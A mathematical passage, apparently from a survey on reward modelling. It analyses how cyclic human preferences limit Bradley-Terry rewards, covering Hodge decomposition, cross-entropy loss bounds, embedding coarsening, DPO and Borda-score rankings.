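This equation is Pythagoras' theorem for preference strengths. The last term divided by the left-hand side is the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log-odds that no reward can express. It is zero when a Bradley-Terry reward fits exactly and one when the best-fitting reward is the same for every option.

When every pair of n responses has a log-odds, the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026). With ten responses, the rewards can set only nine of the 45 log-odds independently, which leaves 36 dimensions for the cyclic part, four times as many. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the same split into a preference model for language models,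 which predicts each log-odds as a reward difference plus a separate cyclic term.

Researchers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood instead of least squares. Xing proved that when all the log-odds are small, the two methods give nearly the same rewards, with a difference on the order of the log-odds cubed. In that range, the squared cyclic part also determines how much accuracy a reward model loses in predicting choices.

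### The triangle formula

Suppose labellers compared every pair and all pairs have equal weight. For three responses, let S(i,j,k) = ℓ(i,j) + ℓ(j,k) + ℓ(k,i) be the cycle sum. Its sign depends on the direction around the triangle, but its square does not. The total squared cyclic part is then

Σ c(i,j)² over all pairs = (1/n) × Σ S(i,j,k)² over all triangles

To prove this, first note that reward differences cancel around a triangle, so S(i,j,k) = c(i,j) + c(j,k) + c(k,i). Now fix i and j and add up S(i,j,k) over all n choices of k. The choices k = i and k = j contribute zero. The term c(i,j) appears n times, while the terms c(j,k) and the terms c(k,i) each add up to zero by the balance condition. Hence

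c(i,j) = (1/n) × Σ S(i,j,k), summing over k

Each squared cycle sum equals S(i,j,k) × [c(i,j) + c(j,k) + c(k,i)]. When we add these products over all triangles and group the terms by pair, each c(i,j) is multiplied by the cycle sums of all the triangles containing that pair, which add up to n × c(i,j). The total is therefore n times the sum of the squared cyclic parts, and dividing by n gives the formula.

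The cycle sum in the three-ranking example is 3 log 2, so the formula gives a total of (3 log 2)²/3 = 3 (log 2)². This equals the total of the squared log-odds, so the cyclic share is one, and every pair has a cyclic part of log 2, about 0.69.

In any set of three responses with equal weights, the cyclic part on each pair is a third of the cycle sum. In Xing's example, the cycle sum is 5ε. Subtracting the cyclic part, 5ε/3, from the log-odds of ε for A over B leaves −2ε/3, so the least-squares reward ranks B above A, as the fitted Bradley-Terry reward does.

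### What Condorcet cycles reveal about the cyclic part

A triangle adds to the cyclic part whenever its cycle sum is not zero, even if its majorities do not form a cycle. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives an example in which A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.99, but A beats C with probability only 0.51. The majorities agree with the order A, B, C, but the cycle sum is not zero. The table compares this triangle with four others.

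| A over B | B over C | C over A | Condorcet cycle | Cycle sum | Cyclic part per pair | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | yes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes | 2.08 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | no | 2.00 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | no | 5.30 | 1.77 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | no | 9.15 | 3.05 | 66% |

The triangle from *The Network HHD*, in the last row, has no Condorcet cycle, but its cyclic part is more than four times as large as that of the three-ranking example.

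Zwicker explains why a large cyclic part need not produce a majority cycle. With three responses, each log-odds is a reward difference plus a third of the cycle sum. If we go around the triangle in the direction that makes the cycle sum positive, the reward differences add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero. The majorities form a cycle only if a third of the cycle sum exceeds the size of every negative reward difference. Zwicker made this argument for vote margins, but it uses only addition, so it also holds for log-odds.

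Counting cyclic triangles therefore gives a lower bound on the cyclic part but no upper bound. Suppose every majority in the d cyclic triangles has log-odds of at least L. The log-odds around each triangle then sum to at least 3L, so the total squared cyclic part is at least 9L²d/n. The count gives no upper bound because this total can grow without limit even when d is zero. Okahara and colleagues also caution that the number of cyclic triangles need not rise with the distance from transitive preferences.

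The count does determine the cyclic part in one special case, when all majorities are equally large. If every log-odds is L or −L, the cycle sum has size 3L in a cyclic triangle and L in any other. Jiang and colleagues point this out for preferences coded as 1 and −1. Substituting these values into the triangle formula gives

Σ c(i,j)² = (L²/n) × [ n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + 8d ]

When all majorities are the same size and there are no cycles, the average of c² per pair is L²(n − 2)/(3n), which approaches L²/3 as n grows. When n is odd and the number of cyclic triangles is at its maximum, the average is L², because the log-odds are entirely cyclic. So with many responses, adding cycles can raise the root-mean-square cyclic part from about 0.58L to at most L.

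The case without cycles has a substantial cyclic part because its log-odds do not add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer A to C. Under the model, the log-odds for A over C should be twice as large as for each of the other two pairs, but here all three are equal.

When all majorities are equal, the total squared cyclic part does not determine the feedback arc set number F. The two seven-response tournaments with 14 cyclic triangles have the same total but different values of F. Any two larger tournaments with the same number of responses and maximum d also have the same total, even when one has about twice the F of the other.

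A cyclic part that produces no Condorcet cycle can still make a problem computationally hard. Zwicker (2018) studied how to sort alternatives into k ordered groups that agree with the voters as much as possible. For three or more groups, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the cyclic part is zero. It is NP-complete when the margins are entirely cyclic, and remains so when the majorities are transitive.

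### Missing and unequal comparisons

The triangle formula needs a comparison for every pair. *The Network HHD* shows how it can fail otherwise, using four responses where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 0.99. If nobody compared A with C or B with D, there is no complete triangle to check, even though the log-odds around the loop add up to about 18.4 and the best-fitting rewards are all equal.

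Errors can also escape detection when triangles are present. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the cycle sum is zero around every compared triangle but not around a loop of six responses. They split the cyclic part further into two orthogonal pieces. One is a combination of flows around compared triangles. The other, called harmonic, sums to zero around every compared triangle but not around some longer loops.

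Triangles are enough when every longer loop breaks down into them. If labellers also compared two responses that are not neighbours on a loop, that shortcut divides the loop into two smaller ones. The smaller loops cross the shortcut in opposite directions, so the shortcut cancels out and the two sums add up to the original. If every loop of four or more responses has such a shortcut, repeating the division leaves only triangles. Okahara and colleagues mention that this property is sufficient and give the exact condition, which is that triangles generate every loop of comparisons.

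A bound that works for any set of comparisons comes from a single loop. Let S be the cycle sum around it. The reward differences cancel, so S is also the sum of the cyclic parts around the loop. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

Σ w(i,j) c(i,j)² ≥ S² / Σ [1/w(i,j)]

where both sums run over the pairs in the loop. If several loops have no pair in common, their lower bounds add up. With weights of one, a loop of k responses forces a total squared cyclic part of at least S²/k. In the loop of four above, this equals the entire squared log-odds.

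The total absolute error has a similar bound. Along any loop, the absolute errors of a reward add up to at least the size of S, so loops that share no pair force a total error of at least the sum of the sizes of their cycle sums. Jiang and colleagues show that the smallest total absolute error any reward can achieve equals the largest lower bound obtainable from flows that balance at every response and have size at most one on each pair. Finding the best such flow is the counterpart, for preference strengths, of packing triangles to bound F.

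In a single loop, the balance condition makes w(i,j) c(i,j) the same on every pair, so when the weights are unequal, the cyclic part is largest on the pairs with the fewest comparisons. In the three-ranking example, if labellers compare A with B, and B with C, ten times as often as C with A, the cyclic part is about 0.17 on each of the frequent pairs and 1.73 on the rare one. The least-squares reward of A then exceeds that of C by 1.04, which implies odds of about 2.8 to one for A over C, although two thirds of people prefer C.

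Leaving out pairs never increases the total squared error if the remaining pairs keep their weights, because the rewards have fewer log-odds to match. When E compared pairs connect n responses, the cyclic part has E − n + 1 dimensions. With only one compared pair per prompt, this number is zero, so the measured cyclic part is zero whatever people prefer. A small measured value is informative only if the comparisons contain enough loops.

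### The same split on the probability scale

The cyclic part of the log-odds can be arbitrarily large even when each person has a consistent ranking and nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 98 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, one per cent rank them B, C, A and one per cent rank them C, A, B. The preference probabilities are then 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.02 for C over A (the fourth row of the table). The cycle sum is 5.30, more than twice that of the three-ranking example. As the two minorities shrink towards zero while staying equal in size, the cycle sum grows without limit.

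Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a bound is possible for them. The derivations above require only that log-odds change sign when i and j are swapped. P(i over j) − 1/2 also changes sign, so the split and the triangle formula both hold with these values in place of the log-odds. When all pairs are weighted equally, the least-squares scores then rank the responses by Borda score.

A group's probabilities are averages over its members, so the group's cyclic part is the average of the members' cyclic parts. Zwicker observed that each member already has a cyclic part. For example, a person who ranks three responses A, B, C has probabilities of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A. The best-fitting scores are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and they leave a remainder of 1/6 on every pair, pointing from A to B to C and back to A.

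The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B leave the same remainder in the same direction, while the other three rankings leave 1/6 in the opposite direction. When the groups in the three-ranking example combine, their scores cancel but their cyclic parts reinforce one another, so only the cycle remains. In a population with equal shares of all six rankings, both the scores and the cyclic parts cancel.

### The largest gap for people with consistent rankings

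When each person has a consistent ranking, the preference probabilities around any triangle add up to at most 2. This holds in both directions around the triangle, so

1 ≤ P(1 over 2) + P(2 over 3) + P(3 over 1) ≤ 2

This rules out the example in the last row of the table, where the three probabilities add up to 2.47. In that example, either some individuals must have inconsistent preferences, or some labels must depend on something other than a fixed ranking.

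Subtracting 1/2 from each probability turns the inequality into a limit on the cycle sum, which now lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Its square is at most 1/4. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, so the triangle formula gives

Σ c(i,j)² ≤ (1/n) × (1/4) × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 = (n − 1)(n − 2)/24

Dividing by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and taking the square root gives

root-mean-square gap per pair ≤ √[ (n − 2)/(12n) ]

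The limit is 1/6 for three responses and about 0.26 for ten, and it tends to 1/√12, or 0.289, as n grows.

Populations with consistent rankings satisfy other inequalities too. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states that their possible preference probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of single rankings. According to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), no one is likely to find a manageable complete list of the conditions for every n, because the associated optimisation problem is NP-hard. These further conditions cannot lower the limit, because some populations with consistent rankings reach it.

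One such population is split equally among the n rotations of a single ranking. Moving the top response to the bottom gives the next rotation. For three responses, these are the rankings in the three-ranking example.

Place the responses in a circle in their original order. Each rotation cuts the circle at one of n places and reads clockwise from there. Response i comes before the response k places further on unless the cut falls between them, and k of the n cuts do. The preference probability is therefore

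P(i over the response k places below it) = (n − k)/n

Any three responses divide the circle into steps of a, b and c places, with a + b + c = n. The probabilities around the triangle add up to [(n − a) + (n − b) + (n − c)]/n = 2. Therefore, for every n, all triangles reach their limit, and the root-mean-square gap does too.

All responses in this population have a Borda score of exactly one half, so the best-fitting scores are equal and predict an even split for every pair. By symmetry, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all pairs equally often makes the same prediction. With ten responses, 90 per cent of people prefer each response to the next, but the model predicts 50 per cent. The root-mean-square gap between actual and predicted log-odds is about 0.69 for three responses and 1.30 for ten, and it tends to π/√3, about 1.81, as the number of responses grows.

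Only some of the triangles that produce this gap are Condorcet cycles. The majorities in a triangle form a cycle when all three steps are shorter than half the circle. With nine responses, 30 of the 84 triangles are cycles, but all 84 contribute equally to the gap. With four responses, the rotations produce the cycle of four with two tied pairs. None of the triangles is a Condorcet cycle in that case, yet the gap is the largest that consistent people can produce.

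The rotations need not have equal shares to reach the limit. Among any three responses, every rotation agrees with two of the three preferences around the circle, so any mixture of rotations reaches the limit. The gap is as large when everyone holds the same ranking as when the shares are equal. With three responses, moving people from one rotation to another can create or remove a Condorcet cycle without changing the gap.

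When everyone ranks A, B, C in that order, the best scores predict a probability of 5/6 for A over B and an impossible 7/6 for A over C. A Bradley-Terry reward avoids this, because large enough reward differences bring all its predictions as close to certainty as needed. The gap of 1/6 therefore comes from reading score differences directly as probabilities. The cyclic share is 1 when the rotations have equal shares but (n − 2)/(3n) when everyone agrees, so it distinguishes the two cases.

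The gap can be larger if individuals' preferences need not be consistent. Suppose n is odd and everyone prefers each response to the next (n − 1)/2 around a circle. Then every preference probability is 0 or 1, all Borda scores are 1/2, and the gap is 1/2 on every pair.

### Responses sampled from a language model

A language model can write an enormous number of responses, and some are much more likely than others. The natural weights are then the probabilities with which it samples them. Let μ(i) be the probability of response i, and set w(i,j) = μ(i)μ(j), so that likely pairs count for more. The balance condition becomes Σ μ(j) c(i,j) = 0 for every i with positive probability. Repeating the proof of the triangle formula with weighted sums gives c(i,j) = Σ μ(k) S(i,j,k), and then

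Σ μ(i)μ(j) c(i,j)² over pairs = Σ μ(i)μ(j)μ(k) S(i,j,k)² over triangles

Two independent samples can produce a given pair in two orders, and three samples can produce a given triangle in six. The average of c² over two samples is therefore one third of the average of S² over three samples, counting both quantities as zero when a response repeats. One can measure the gap by sampling triples of responses and estimating the preference probabilities within each, without fitting a reward. With few labels per pair, random error inflates the squared cycle sums, so the estimate needs a correction.

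On the probability scale, S² is at most 1/4 when people have consistent rankings. The average squared gap is then at most 1/12, so the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.289, for any number of responses and any sampling distribution.

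## The loss in predicting human choices

Reward-model training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), not the squared cyclic part. This average measures how well the rewards predict people's labels. The cyclic part determines almost exactly how much predictive accuracy a reward must lose when preferences are mild, but it can overstate that loss many times over when they are close to unanimous.

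### Excess cross-entropy

Let p be the preference probability P(i over j), and let q = σ(r(i) − r(j)) be the reward model's prediction of it. With unlimited labels, the average training loss on this pair is the cross-entropy

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of the label, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). No predictor can remove this part, because it comes from people disagreeing. The rest is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted choice:

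KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The excess cross-entropy of a reward is the average of this divergence over all pairs, weighted by each pair's share w(i,j) of the comparisons. The lowest excess any reward can reach is the loss due to using a single number per response.

In the three-ranking example, the best rewards are all equal, so the model predicts 1/2 where the true probability is 2/3. Its cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of which 0.637 is disagreement and 0.0566 is excess. Over 100 labels, the excess adds up to an expected log-likelihood ratio of 5.66 between the true probabilities and the best reward model, or a factor of about 290.

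Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study the minimizability gap, a more general version of this quantity. It is the lowest loss that one model in a class can reach over all comparisons, minus the average of the lowest losses the class could reach on each comparison separately. If the class can match any single preference probability, the gap for the logistic loss equals the excess cross-entropy of the best reward. This gap is zero when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the class contains the right reward.

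### The one-eighth law

To connect the loss with the cyclic part, write it in terms of log-odds. Let ℓ be the true log-odds of a pair, t the reward difference, and A(u) = log(1 + exp(u)). The derivative of A is σ(u), and substitution gives

KL = A(t) − A(ℓ) − σ(ℓ)(t − ℓ)

The right-hand side is the height of the curve A above its tangent at ℓ. The second derivative of A is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which never exceeds 1/4, so the height is at most (t − ℓ)²/8. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to study learners that choose which comparisons to request.

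Now take the least-squares reward, whose errors t − ℓ have the same size as the cyclic part c. The best reward does at least as well, so

lowest excess cross-entropy ≤ (1/8) × Σ w(i,j) c(i,j)²

The inequality holds for log-odds of any size. Xing proved that when all the log-odds are small, the right-hand side is also the leading term of the loss, so the two sides are approximately equal. If no log-odds exceeds ε in absolute value, Xing bounds the difference by a constant times ε³. The difference is actually of order ε⁴, because A(u) − u/2 is even and the third-order terms therefore cancel.

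In the three-ranking example, every pair has a cyclic part of log 2, so the loss predicted by the law is (log 2)²/8 = 0.0601 nats, about 6 per cent above the true loss of 0.0566 nats. In Xing's test on Chatbot Arena votes, the predicted loss was roughly 10 per cent above the measured loss.

The loss can be large even without a Condorcet cycle, because the cyclic part can be large without one. In the triangle from *The Network HHD*, which has transitive majorities of 99, 99 and 51 per cent, the loss under the best reward is about 0.307 nats per comparison, more than five times the loss in the three-ranking example. Therefore, no upper bound on the loss can depend only on the number of Condorcet cycles.

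### Responses that the model cannot tell apart

So far the reward model could assign any value to each response. Dong and colleagues also cover reward models that must give some responses the same reward because the models' internal features, called an embedding, do not distinguish between them.

Let p̃ be the coarsened preference probability of a pair. It is the average preference probability over all pairs of responses with the same two embeddings. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess cross-entropy splits exactly into two parts:

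excess = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q)

They call the first part the embedding loss, which depends only on what the embedding merges. They call the second part the agreement cost, which arises because there may be no reward that fits the coarsened probabilities.

The proof splits log(p/q) into log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q), and splits log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], the term for the opposite choice, in the same way. This gives the embedding loss plus the average of p log(p̃/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p̃)/(1 − q)]. Within a group of pairs that share their embeddings, p̃ and q are constant and the average of p is p̃, so replacing p by p̃ leaves the average unchanged and gives the agreement cost.

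In the three-ranking example, merging two responses in the embedding moves the excess loss from one part to the other. Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so with three equally likely responses, the same response appears twice a third of the time. Such a pair adds no excess loss, so the average excess falls from 0.0566 to 0.0378 nats. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.0378. Suppose instead that it merges B and C. People prefer A to B with probability 2/3 and A to C with probability 1/3, so the coarsened probability is 1/2, which hides the cycle. Equal rewards now fit perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.0378.

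### A lower bound from cycle sums

The one-eighth law limits the loss from above. For a lower bound, Dong and colleagues need the curve A to bend by at least some minimum amount, and it flattens out as predictions approach certainty. They therefore restrict the rewards. Each pair has a number η, at most 1/2, and both the coarsened probability and the prediction must lie between η and 1 − η. Between these limits the second derivative of A is at least κ = η(1 − η), so

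KL(p̃ ‖ q) ≥ (κ/2) × (ℓ − t)²

where ℓ now stands for the log-odds of p̃.

Next, draw three responses independently and let S be their cycle sum. As before, S is the sum of the three errors ℓ − t. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, S² is at most three times the sum of the squared errors. Multiply both sides by κ_min, the smallest κ among the three pairs, and average over draws. Each of the three pairs is distributed like two independent draws, which gives

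agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κ_min × S²

In the three-ranking example, three draws are all different with probability 2/9. In that case, S is 3 log 2 and κ is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If a response repeats, S is zero. The lower bound is 0.0119 nats, just under a third of the true value of 0.0378 nats.

Much of the slack comes from Cauchy-Schwarz, which the triangle formula for sampled responses avoids. Let κ₀ be the smallest κ over all pairs. The mean squared error of any reward is at least the mean squared cyclic part, which equals a third of the average of S², the squared cycle sum. The lower bound then becomes κ₀/6 times that average. The one-eighth law, in the same form, gives an upper bound of 1/24 times the average. The two bounds nearly coincide when every probability is close to one half, because κ₀ is then close to 1/4.

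| Nats per comparison, responses drawn independently | Lower bound with 1/18 | Lower bound with κ₀/6 | Loss of the best reward | One-eighth upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings | 0.0119 | 0.0356 | 0.0378 | 0.0400 |
| Xing's example, ε = 0.4 | 0.0052 | 0.0156 | 0.0277 | 0.0370 |

The version with κ₀ is not always better, because a single near-unanimous pair makes κ₀ small for the whole set of responses but reduces κ_min only in the triangles that contain the pair.

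The restriction on rewards matters in Xing's example because the tightest choice of η excludes the best-fitting reward. That choice sets η to the smaller of a pair's two preference probabilities, so the reward may never predict a more lopsided majority than the true one. The best-fitting reward puts A above C by 0.98, but the true log-odds are only 0.4. The inequalities also hold for any smaller η, and lowering η to 0.27 for this pair admits the fitted reward. This does not weaken either bound here, since the most lopsided pair, B against C, determines the smallest κ. In general, admitting more rewards means accepting a smaller κ.

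### Counting cycles with a margin

Dong and colleagues also state their lower bound in terms of Condorcet cycles. Say that a triangle is a cycle with margin δ if every majority around it is at least 1/2 + δ. (The margin here is the distance from one half, which is half the difference in vote shares.) Let ℓ(δ) be the log-odds of a majority of exactly that size. The cycle sum is then at least 3ℓ(δ), so

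agreement cost ≥ (ℓ(δ)²/2) × average of κ_min over draws that form such a cycle

with draws that form no such cycle counting as zero.

A different argument gives a bound that holds for any rewards. Let k(δ) = KL(1/2 + δ ‖ 1/2), the loss from predicting an even split when the majority is 1/2 + δ. On any cycle with margin δ, the average loss over the three pairs is at least k(δ).

To prove this, let t be the reward difference of a pair in the direction of the majority, and add δt to the loss on that pair. The three added terms cancel because the reward differences around the triangle sum to zero. For a majority of p, KL(p ‖ σ(t)) + δt is smallest when σ(t) = p − δ. This minimum increases with p, since its derivative is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of p − δ. It is therefore lowest at the smallest majority considered, p = 1/2 + δ, where t is zero and the value is k(δ).

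When all pairs have equal weight, every pair belongs to the same number of triangles, so averaging over triangles gives

excess cross-entropy ≥ k(δ) × share of triangles that are cycles with margin δ

For independent draws, the probability of drawing such a cycle replaces the share. This bound is never below the restricted one, because k(δ) is at least ℓ(δ)²/2 times the largest possible value of κ_min on such a cycle. In the three-ranking example, it gives 0.0126 nats for independent draws, slightly more than 0.0119. For distinct pairs, the only triangle is a cycle, and the bound equals the true loss of 0.0566 nats.

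The feedback arc set number F also gives a lower bound. If a reward contradicts a majority of at least 1/2 + δ, it predicts the majority's choice with probability at most 1/2 and has a loss of at least k(δ) on that pair. When every majority is that large, the average loss per pair is at least k(δ) × F divided by n(n − 1)/2. For the worst tournaments, F approaches half of all pairs, and this bound is about twice as large as the one from triangles, because at most about a quarter of triangles can be cyclic. So the arrangement of the cycles also matters for prediction, although both results are only lower bounds on the loss.

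A small loss does not imply few contradictions. In the cycle of three 51 per cent majorities, the best reward loses only 0.0002 nats per comparison. Mohri and Zhong prove a related result for a single pair on which everyone agrees. A neural network may be unable to give two near-synonymous responses very different scores. A reward that fails to separate them then has almost the lowest logistic loss available, even though another reward in the same class ranks them correctly. As a remedy, they propose training for a minimum score difference that depends on how far apart the two responses are in meaning.

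### Near-unanimous preferences

The bounds that use log-odds become loose when majorities are large. The exact loss is easy to compare with the bounds in a cycle of three options where each beats the next with the same majority p. The best-fitting reward model gives all three options the same reward, and its loss is KL(p ‖ 1/2).

| Each majority in the cycle | Lower bound from curvature | Loss per distinct pair | One-eighth upper bound |
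|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 66.7% | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.217 | 0.368 | 0.603 |
| 99% | 0.105 | 0.637 | 2.639 |
| 99.9% | 0.024 | 0.685 | 5.963 |

The curvature bound here is κ₀/2 times the mean squared cyclic part. This bound falls towards zero because A is nearly flat where predictions are nearly certain. The one-eighth bound grows without limit, but the loss cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693, because equal rewards always keep it at or below that value. The bound from cycles with a margin equals the true loss in every row.

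In the most extreme case, everyone prefers each response to the next around the loop. If every pair in the loop has the same number of comparisons, no reward can then bring the average loss below log 2. The reward differences around the loop sum to zero, and −log σ(t) is convex, so the average loss is smallest when all the differences are zero. The fitting can also fail when outcomes depart severely from the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), some iterative algorithms can then move away from the maximum-likelihood rewards instead of converging to them.

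If each person ranks the responses consistently, a cycle of three responses cannot have every majority above two thirds, but larger sets of responses can still contain pairs with larger majorities. One example is a population split equally among the n rotations of one ranking, where the best rewards are equal for all responses. With ten responses, the loss is 0.147 nats per pair and the one-eighth bound is 0.212. As n grows, the loss tends to log 2 − 1/2, about 0.193, and the bound tends to π²/24, about 0.411.

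### Do finer embeddings expose more cycles?

Dong and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between the two parts of the loss. A richer embedding lowers the embedding loss, but it also reveals distinctions along which majorities may cycle, which raises the agreement cost. An embedding that gives every response the same features shows no cycles.

To put a number on this, they compare cycles before and after coarsening. A cycle with margin 2δ in the true preferences remains a cycle with margin δ unless coarsening moves one of its three probabilities by more than δ. Let e be the mean squared change due to coarsening. By Markov's inequality, a random pair moves that far with probability at most e/δ². Hiding cycles therefore requires distorting the probabilities, and the embedding loss is at least 2e. Together these give

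excess ≥ (ℓ(δ)²/2) × P − [3ℓ(δ)²/(2δ²) − 2] × e

where P is the probability of drawing a cycle with margin 2δ in the true preferences, weighted by κ_min at its lowest over all the embeddings considered. If people's utilities change smoothly with the distance between responses, e is at most a constant times a power of the largest distance between responses that the embedding merges. A fine enough embedding then has a positive lower bound on its loss, which no further refinement can remove.

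The bound is weak for coarser embeddings. Since ℓ(δ) is at least 4δ, the bracket is at least 22, so a small e cancels the first term. In the three-ranking example with δ = 1/12, the bound starts at 0.0028 nats and reaches zero once the root-mean-square change exceeds about 1.1 percentage points.

If one embedding distinguishes everything that another does, its lowest achievable total loss is no higher, because any reward built on the coarser embedding is also available on the finer one. The agreement cost need not rise either. Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward fits four responses exactly, with rewards of 0 for A, 2 for B, −4 for C and 4 for D. If the embedding merges C and D, the log-odds are 2 for B over A, zero for A over the merged pair and about 0.23 for B over the merged pair. The cycle sum is about 1.77, so there is an agreement cost, which disappears when the embedding separates C from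 D. Dong and colleagues prove only that their lower bound on the frequency of cycles rises with finer embeddings, and they note that the frequency itself might not.

Their experiments measure both parts of the loss as the embedding gains dimensions. The synthetic data have one prompt and several types of annotator, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. The types share a ranking but differ in a way designed to produce cycles when their preferences are averaged. The embedding is a random binary code, truncated to its first d digits. For each d, gradient descent fits one reward to each group of items that share a code.

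The other tests use three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, which Dong and colleagues convert into pairwise preferences. The Sushi dataset contains many people's rankings of types of sushi. MT-Bench, the only one of the three with text from language models, contains human judgements of multi-turn dialogues. Pretrained sentence encoders produce the embeddings of the jokes, sushi types and dialogues.

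On all four datasets the embedding loss falls with dimension and the agreement cost rises, as Dong and colleagues predicted. They also report that the total is often lowest at an intermediate dimension. For the synthetic codes, where each additional digit only refines the grouping, the total could not rise again at higher dimensions if each reward were the best possible. That rise must come from how they fit the rewards, perhaps because gradient descent stopped early or because the fit weighted pairs differently from the evaluation. The experiments are stronger evidence that loss moves from one part to the other than they are that a less detailed embedding predicts people's choices better.

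A last experiment starts from an embedding that does not distinguish between responses, then alternates between fitting the reward and shifting the response distribution towards responses with high rewards. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both rise, while the agreement cost rises or falls depending on the dimension. This is consistent with the theory. Each shift multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its reward, so the probability of drawing a cycle rises when cyclic triples tend to have high combined rewards, and nothing in the training prevents this. The process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward, which means the reward no longer ranks them.

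### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same cross-entropy loss, with β log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) as the reward. For a language model, this reward is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. Dong and colleagues show that such a sum can express any reward on complete responses, provided that the model's features always identify the text written so far. One can assign a value to every partial response and let each token contribute the change in value that it causes. These contributions add up to the reward of the complete response, so the token structure adds nothing to the agreement cost.

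They then state a lower bound for DPO like the one for reward models, but two steps in it do not hold in general. One step uses 8e as the lower bound on the embedding loss, but the correct bound is 2e. For example, if the features merge pairs with preference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, e is 0.01 and the embedding loss is 0.020 nats, well below 8e = 0.08. The other step uses the curvature inequality without restricting the rewards. For an even split, this would make the loss at least t²/8 for every reward difference t, but by the one-eighth law the loss is at most t²/8, with equality only at t = 0.

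The bound from cycles with a margin avoids both problems, because it holds for every reward, including the implicit reward of a DPO policy. Applying it to the coarsened probabilities shows that DPO's excess loss is at least 2e plus k(δ) times the probability of drawing a cycle with margin δ.

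## How the fitted reward ranks the responses

A reward model with the lowest possible prediction loss can still contradict more majority preferences than necessary. Every reward function contradicts at least F of them, where F is the feedback arc set number. Contradictions beyond F arise because training minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of contradictions. This excess can be large even when F is zero.

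### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' result, that the fit ranks responses by Borda score when labellers compare all pairs equally often, has a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

Σ P(i over j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), summing over the other responses j

The predicted win total of each response therefore equals its actual win total. Adding 1/2 to both totals turns the predicted one into G(r(i)), where G(x) is the sum of σ(x − r(j)) over all responses j, including i itself. G is the same increasing function for every response, so a higher win total always means a higher reward. A small penalty on squared rewards does not change the ranking, because it only adds another increasing term to G.

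The proof also covers pairs sampled independently from a language model. The fit then ranks responses by their average win rate against a random sample from the model. If the number of comparisons varies between pairs in some other way, each response has its own version of G, and win rates alone do not determine the ranking.

### A reversal without a cycle

In Xing's example, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. The fit ranks B above A, contradicting one of the three majority preferences even though F is zero.

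Xing derives these log-odds from a model of limited attention. Responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in value times a multiplier for how easily labellers notice it. The multipliers are ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. In every pair, the majority prefers the better response, but the fitted reward ranks B, the second-best response, first. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not correct this ranking.

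Changing how often labellers compare each pair can improve the ranking. The weighted least-squares solution shows that, for small ε, A comes first if labellers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If the responses are independent samples from a language model, the order of A and B depends only on how often the model produces C. At ε = 0.4, B ranks above A when C makes up more than about 26 per cent of the samples.

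When the responses have equal shares, C's share is a third and B ranks first. If we add a paraphrase of B that ties with B and does as well as B against A and C, C's share falls to a quarter and A ranks first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, report that Procaccia and colleagues found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss that makes it robust to such copies.

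### How many majorities the fit can reverse

With more responses, the same pattern can reverse most majorities. Suppose ten responses are numbered from best to worst, and each of the first nine beats every later one among them with 50.1 per cent. Response 1 beats response 10 with 51 per cent, response 2 beats it with 52 per cent, and so on up to response 9 with 59 per cent. These majorities contain no cycle. But each response from 2 to 9 does one percentage point better against response 10 than the response before it, and only 0.2 points worse in total against the rest of the first nine. The Borda order is therefore 9, 8, 7, ..., 1, 10, which contradicts 36 of the 45 majorities.

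People with consistent rankings can produce these numbers. McGarvey's construction adds two people for each majority. Giving those two a combined share of the population equal to the majority's margin produces the required margins. These shares add up to 0.972, and the remaining 0.028 can be split equally between a ranking and its reverse, which cancel out.

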